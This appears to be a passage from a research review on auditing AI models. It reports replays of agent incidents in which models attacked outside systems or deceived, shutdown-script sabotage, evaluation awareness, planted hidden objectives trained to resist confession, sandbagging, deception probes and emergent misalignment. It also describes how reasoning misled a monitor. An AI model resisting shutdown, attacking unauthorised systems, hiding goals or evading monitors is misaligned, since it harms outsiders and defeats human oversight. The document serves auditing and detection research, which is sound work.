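In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to this plan and added technical signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. When they instead added a line that unambiguously identified the target as a live computer on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way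 to upload the package.

The unambiguous line worked in Anthropic's replay, whereas AISI's 16 clarifications did not. No one has tested why, but the two setups differed. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to the plan. AISI put its clarifications into a long summary of an attack that was already under way.

There is good evidence that the position of a reminder matters. The researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in the task, and varied the number of turns between the message and the harmful step.

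| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same sentence had less than half the effect when placed after three turns of the model's own activity. This resembles translation, where the target prefix gains influence as it grows. An auditor who adds an instruction too late could wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

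Different models also respond to different facts, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission. It had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It knew the company was real, but assumed that the exercise included it. In the unedited replay, it accessed the company's systems in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate at 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that access involved reading rather than changing anything. A direct prohibition in a user message reduced the rate to zero.

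Anthropic also replayed the incidents with other models. The table shows how often three of these models declined to take the next harmful step in two of the records. The second record comes from an unreleased research model that broke into a stranger's system after its assigned target went offline.

| Model | Package incident | Research model's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
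| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% |

This is a real interaction of the kind in the invented example, and here even the models' ranking changes. Opus 5 was much safer than Mythos 5 in one situation and more dangerous in the other, so a single score for each model would hide the most important difference. The replays covered only one turn, and the models were continuing another model's record, so the rates may differ from what we would see if each model ran the episode from the start.

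Comparing two finished models also can't show which part of their training made the difference. Anthropic therefore compared Mythos 5 with a version that branched off midway through the same training and then received more exercises in respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. A model graded biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the branching point, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more of these exercises. Because the two versions share their earlier training, this is better evidence that training affects the behaviour than a comparison between model generations. But the result concerns biased reasoning in simulated tests, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

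### Resampling from within the reasoning

Replays can also start in the middle of a model's reasoning. The researchers keep the episode up to that point, add or change a sentence of the reasoning, and let the model continue. This tests whether a stated thought influences what the model does next.

Anthropic applied this method to the research model's incident, in which the model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Someone who had read only the original record would probably have concluded that recognising a real company reliably makes this model stop.

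How soon the model would otherwise have stopped depends on whether its decisions to stop or continue are independent of each other. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be about 43%. If the model commits to the attack at the start of most continuations, that chance could be barely above 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

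The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves:

| Start of the reasoning | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| The environment is real | 100% |
| Neutral sentence | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |

The neutral-sentence control shows that inserting text may by itself change the rate, so the effect of asserting that the environment is real is better measured from 14% than from 5.5%. Measured from 14%, the effect is still very large. Unlike Mythos 5 in AISI's replay, this model acted differently once its reasoning stated that the target was real.

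Like a forced prefix in translation, the inserted sentence doesn't show how often the model would have produced that idea on its own. The researchers tested this separately by replaying the model's reasoning about whether the internet was real. In 75% of runs, the output wrongly stated that the model was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a rare result.

The rest of the record strongly influenced such conclusions. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the package incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised evidence of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't during the task.

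A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead an auditor. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

The research model also had no acceptable way to stop, which contributed to its behavior. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task in every run within four turns of losing its target. A model that persists may therefore lack only an acceptable way to stop, and may have no strong tendency to attack outsiders.

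### Ambiguous instructions about shutdown

Clarifying an instruction sometimes removes a disturbing behaviour completely, but it can also just make it less frequent. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they requested the next one. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt also asked it to allow the shutdown.

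Many readers saw this as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind offered the simpler explanation that the prompt was ambiguous. It included instructions to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but didn't specify which mattered more. They found a misguided attempt to finish the task in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, resistance fell to zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

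This result alone doesn't rule out self-preservation, because a clear order can override a weak preference as well as resolve an ambiguity. In a more informative second test, the researchers removed the conflict by asking the models to shut the computer down after finishing the task, and the models always complied. A model trying to keep itself running should have resisted here too.

Palisade replied with a larger set of experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when the prompt explicitly told them not to interfere with it, in some cases up to 97% of the time. The rate varied with how clearly the prompt stated the instruction and how strongly its wording suggested self-preservation. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt rather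 than the user's message.

Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation for the models and prompts that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, but it can't explain every case of resistance. The model also matters. Given two conflicting instructions, a model could stop or ask which one has priority instead of disabling the script, and models differ in how often they disable it.

### Harmful instructions in the system prompt

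In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The remarks appeared unprompted to users. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its system prompts.

If xAI's account is right, the remarks seemed unprompted to users because the instruction that prompted them was in a part of the input users couldn't see. A replay could test this by giving Grok the same posts with and without that instruction. Outsiders who had only the posts and replies could not run this test, and might wrongly have blamed Grok's training.

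In AISI's incident, by contrast, the investigators had the full record, and it contained no instruction to deceive. This is much stronger evidence that the model itself contributed the deception. The input may still have played a part, because the model used deception to complete the task AISI had given it, and the test allowed it to contact real people.

An auditor who investigates a commercial chatbot should be careful about saying "nobody asked for it", because the visible conversation may be only part of the input. If the operator doesn't disclose the rest, a replay through the public service will include whatever hidden text is in place that day, which may differ from what was there during the incident. Without the original text, the auditor can show that a visible message was unnecessary for the behaviour, but can't show that the behaviour came from the model's training.

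### Models that recognise a test

A replay relies on the model treating the copy like the original. The model may do more harm if it identifies the copy as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt, or less if it identifies the copy as a possible test of its behaviour.

The first problem affected GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of AISI's simulated scenarios that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of the main replay analysis. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own simulations of impossible challenges. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

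Dismissing all such cases would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 also claimed to be in a simulation when it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real.

The second problem makes the progress of newer models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of the scenarios. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect a test.

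Evaluation awareness has continued to rise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for how often a model's internal activity suggested that recognising a test had influenced a concrete choice. It did so in 32% of test transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

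Researchers could use the replay design here by running the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test, then comparing the rates of harm. They would also have to check that removing the signs had lowered the model's suspicion, because a model may recognise a test from details they overlooked.

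## Audits of models with a planted behaviour

A replay starts from the record of a harmful episode, but an auditor who examines a model before its release often has no such record and must find out whether the model has a harmful tendency. To test auditing methods, researchers train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know which training data produced the behaviour, they can check the auditors' answers and count what the auditors missed.

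### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Developers often train a chat model using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing 52 false claims about what reward models score highly. They then trained it to act on some of these claims, and it began to act on others too. In effect, its objective was to get high scores from reward models, regardless of what the user wanted.

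Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, list many of the invented preferences. Reward models supposedly favour:

- recipes that include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate
- the atomic number in brackets after the name of a chemical element
- reassurance that maths can be difficult, in answers to maths questions
- colour words in answers written in Spanish

If a user asks this model for a fish recipe and gets one with chocolate, the chocolate comes from the model's training, not the prompt. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective when asked about it.

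Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features like those in attribution graphs. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites that team's failure, and the success of a team with the weights and training data, as evidence that access matters. This is plausible, especially since the training data contained the documents about reward models. But only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also be due to less skill or worse luck.

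Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that play the same game repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. In the other runs, it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on a new one.

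### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, because one planted objective can't show which auditing tools work in general. One model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third tries to make users emotionally attached to it.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on chats that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that reveal nothing or by a stronger method, KTO, which also penalised confessions. This gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total. Before the training against confessing, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the chat-trained ones on 9%. After KTO, the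 rates were about 2% and 1%.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run, it named up to ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
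| Sampling the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent had ten guesses per run, which is generous. Even with the best tool, it made no correct guess in 42% of runs, and up to nine of its guesses could be wrong in a successful run. An auditor who accused a developer based on one such guess would often be wrong.

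White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped with only some models. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on chat-trained models with the same training against confession, and they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO. The hardest models to audit were the chat-trained models with KTO, where no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

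Some effects on individual models are much larger than the average. One document-trained model writes sceptically about AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 runs when a helper model wrote the start of the reply, which requires no access to the activations.

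These results seem to conflict with the earlier game, in which interpretability was key. This may be because the AuditBench agents had no tool for searching the training data, or because they often failed to use the evidence they had. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A low success rate with a white-box tool therefore doesn't show that the activations contained no useful evidence.

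Success also depends on how hard the model is to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly, and flagged neither of two harmless models. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder game in which some models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

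### Sampling with little or no prompt

The most successful tools in AuditBench remove much of the usual prompt. With text completion, the auditor removes the chat template and lets the model continue raw text. With user-turn sampling, the auditor ends the prompt with the marker that opens a user's message, so the model writes what a user might ask. If the prompt supplies almost no content, most of what the model writes has to come from its weights, as when a translation model is given an empty source.

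One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, because an auditor would have to think of claiming to work there. When the model wrote user messages itself, many of the users it invented said they were Anthropic researchers. The auditing agent then made the same claim and noticed the praise. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained one. Both versions had the weaker training against confessing the behaviour.

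Text completion worked best when the training data also consisted of plain documents. With a helper model, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker protection and in 83% of runs on those with KTO. The gains on chat-trained models were modest and mostly disappeared with KTO.

Unusual prompts can also fail to reveal a planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only if the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. They tried ten attacks, including writing the start of the reply and giving the model a different persona, and generated 100 completions per attack from each model. The models showed the planted behaviours no more often than control models without them.

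Sampling finds a tendency but doesn't show that a particular sentence came from the weights. If the Anthropic model had praised a real user's essay, the sampled messages would have suggested why. To test that explanation, the auditor would still have needed to submit the same essay with and without the claim to work at Anthropic.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

If the developer still has the model from before the suspect training, an auditor can run both versions on the same text. Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, subtracts their logits. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, after a text *x*, it computes

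$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

A positive difference means that training raised the token's logit. The researchers compute this difference at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears in these lists. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, may give "cake" a higher logit even in texts unrelated to baking.

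The researchers applied the method to an open copy of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues. The most frequent tokens matched at least a third of the 52 preferences. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the invented preferences) and several chemical elements. Spanish and multilingual texts also produced colour words. Finding this many preferences without asking about reward models is impressive, but the researchers already had the list. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "aluminum" would still have to work out what the model does with them, and vaguer tokens, such as "Tech" and "population", could match many behaviours.

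Diff Mining combines thousands of contexts, so it finds a general tendency. But the underlying subtraction works on one token in one context, so an auditor could also apply it to a harmful reply. Log-probabilities would be better than logits here, because only the differences between logits within a model affect its probabilities. If a harmful word has a probability of 0.4 in the new model and 0.002 in the old one, the difference in log-probability is 5.3, and the new training made the word 200 times more likely. The comparison would attribute a span of text to a particular stage of training. A small difference wouldn't rule out the weights as the source, because the old model could have learned the same content earlier.

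*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two related methods on AuditBench. One isolates the main direction in which training changed the weights, and the other exaggerates the difference between the two models' predictions while generating text.

Kane and colleagues compare models by how easily they learn a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune each model on examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appears, and they divide this score by the one obtained after training all the parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer updated parameters to show it openly.

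The method separated all seven AuditBench models the researchers tested from the original Qwen model, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviours. The researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviours clearly, which probably made this easier. The method requires the auditor to suspect a behaviour beforehand, and it doesn't show where any particular reply came from.

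### Probes for deception

A deception probe is a classifier like the knowledge-source probe described earlier, but its training examples are honest and deceptive responses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build one as follows:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale.
2. Place it in the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
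3. Record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply check whether the statement is true.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which instruction the model received.

Deception probes in Gemma 2 9B were tested on ten datasets of the model's own replies. With the standard pair of instructions, the AUC averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across datasets. At 0.374, the probe did worse than guessing because it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this choice relied on the test results. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction and at least one truthful answer from a model playing a company spokesperson.

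Such failures have several known causes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists earlier probes that responded to negation, the probability of the text, scenarios associated with deception, or style. Detectors can also fail when their training data differs from the text under examination. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained on one dataset and applied to another wrongly flagged many more truthful responses, sometimes too many for practical use.

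Training probes on more varied data can help considerably. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood, typically one that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them does have it. The visible text has the same structure in both cases, so a reader can't tell which model is lying. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, with an AUC of 0.995.

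This is strong evidence that activations can reveal deception that the text doesn't. But if only 1 in 100 denials were a lie, only about 24% of this probe's flags would be correct. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with falsified claims by AI agents. A probe with an AUC of 0.979 caught 57% of deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 19% at a rate of 1%.

Goyal and colleagues varied how much access a lie detector had to a model. Most of the improvement over using only the text and token probabilities came from access to the last hidden layer. Additional layers didn't always help with kinds of lie missing from the training data. A single layer might therefore be a reasonable minimum for an auditor negotiating access with a company.

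The probes of Natarajan and colleagues average activations over a response, and those in *Telling FIBS* often read the model's answer to a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Neither method shows which words are false or where a lie comes from. A model can lie on instruction or because of its training, and a good probe should flag both.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers intended the planted behaviours described so far, but fine-tuning can also produce harmful content that nobody put into the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers were all code with a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions,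 for example that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

The researchers asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and they excluded incoherent answers.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | 20% |
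| Insecure code (GPT-4.1) | About 50% |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model complied with more harmful requests |

The most informative control uses the same insecure code but changes the prompt so that the user requests it. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the examples imply, since secretly giving a user dangerous code implies bad intent, while providing it for a lesson doesn't.

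The researchers got a similar result with lists of numbers. They had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then fine-tuned another copy on the numbers with the instruction removed. This copy also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Copies trained on numbers produced with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, never or almost never did.

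Training on insecure code is known to have caused the harmful answers, but it didn't supply their content. No coding task in the data mentions enslaving humans, so the model must have learned such ideas in its original training. The insecure code only made it express them to people who hadn't asked. An auditor could therefore correctly attribute the answers to either stage of training. Similarly, in translation, the misspelled election sentence triggered a hallucination about moderating comments but didn't supply its content.

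The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that insecure code had this effect only in versions specialised for coding, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. It also excludes answers on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained to give risky financial advice will give bad answers about money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models can misbehave about equally often overall but in very different ways.

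Low rates of misaligned answers are particularly hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% that another study found after training on misaligned code. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the problem. The 20% rate in GPT-4o is much stronger evidence, because the controls showed no comparable effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment quickly, but that this was mostly due to differences in response length.

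### Persona vectors

Persona vectors offer a partial explanation of emergent misalignment. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies it to altruism in a small Qwen model. The model answers the same questions with prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100. The vector uses only pairs in which the encouraged answer scores at least 50 and the other scores less:

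$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (P_i - N_i)$$

Here $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the activations in one layer, averaged over all tokens of the encouraged and the discouraged answer, and *n* is the number of pairs. The projection of a new answer's activations *h* onto the vector *v*, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, measures the trait in that answer. If *v* is (3, 4) and *h* is (2, 1), the projection is 10/5 = 2.

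According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding the evil vector to a model's activations causes misalignment, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. On this account, training on insecure code shifts the model along the evil direction because that fits the examples more easily than learning only to write bad code. Betley and colleagues cite several studies with compatible results but still regard the cause as an open question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors change most early in pretraining and continue to develop afterwards, which fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something the model had already learned.

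*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends persona vectors for monitoring traits as well as suppressing them. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), answers with larger projections onto the evil vector were consistently more evil in their wording. The projection stayed near its normal level when the prompt contained direct malicious instructions, so harmful words in the prompt aren't enough to raise it.

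An auditor could calculate a projection for each token, but the evil vector comes from whole answers, and its test also compares whole answers. The test can therefore support the claim that an answer has the activations of an evil persona, but not the claim that five particular words came from the fine-tuning. A request for a villain's monologue might also produce a high projection, so the auditor would still need to check the prompt.

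### Tracing content to training data

An auditor with access to the training data can try to trace a model's output beyond the weights to particular training documents. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data for long stretches of a model's output and shows documents that contain them word for word. This works only for models with searchable training data, such as the institute's own OLMo models.

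A match is only supporting evidence, because many other documents may contain the same phrase, and the model might have written it even without any of them. The evidence of origin was much stronger for the mismatched sentences in translation, because researchers had planted the text and could compare models trained on different versions of the data.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how the output would change if a training document counted slightly more:

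$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

*L(z)* is the model's loss on document *z*, *f* is the log-probability of the output, *θ* is the weights, and *H* is the curvature of the average training loss at the current weights. Suppose a model has one weight, the gradient of *f* is 2, *H* is 4 and the gradient of the loss is −6. The document's influence is then 3, so removing it from a training set of 1,000 documents would lower the log-probability of the output by about 0.003.

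Computing *H* exactly is impossible for a large language model, so researchers approximate it. Also, when many documents teach the same thing, each can have a tiny influence, a problem that leave-one-out scores share. Retraining without the whole group of documents gives better evidence. Researchers did this by removing toxic pairs from translation data, but it usually takes too much compute for a large model.

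Training data can also cause harmful output without containing any text that resembles it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A text search for the second model's harmful answers would never find these sequences, so the lack of a match doesn't show that a dataset is harmless, just as a match doesn't prove that a document caused the output.

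### How realistic planted behaviours are

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because they come from a short, narrow stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and interpretable part of the model, whereas a behaviour that develops throughout training may leave more diffuse traces. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on harder cases by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. An earlier comparison method did worse on the mixed data, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio tested.

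Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones, because developers don't normally train their models to deny a fault. Training with KTO made AuditBench models much harder to audit, but nobody knows whether a naturally deceptive model would hide its behaviour better or worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones.

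The choice of behaviour also matters, because a benchmark built from one kind of bias could give the wrong impression of an interpretability tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines medical models with planted biases. Among models with a gender bias, an interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, it revealed more in those that were more accurate in their field (0.49).

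Kane and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a method can work on behaviours nobody planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to write distressed replies after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B sometimes writes that it has run code when it hasn't. After limited fine-tuning of 5% of its parameters, Qwen reached 64% of its full score for inventing code execution but 0% for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. An earlier search through many prompts had found the same pattern. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

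AuditBench models inherit the faults of the original Llama. An agent that finds one of these faults instead of the planted one fails the test, although that finding would be useful in a real audit.
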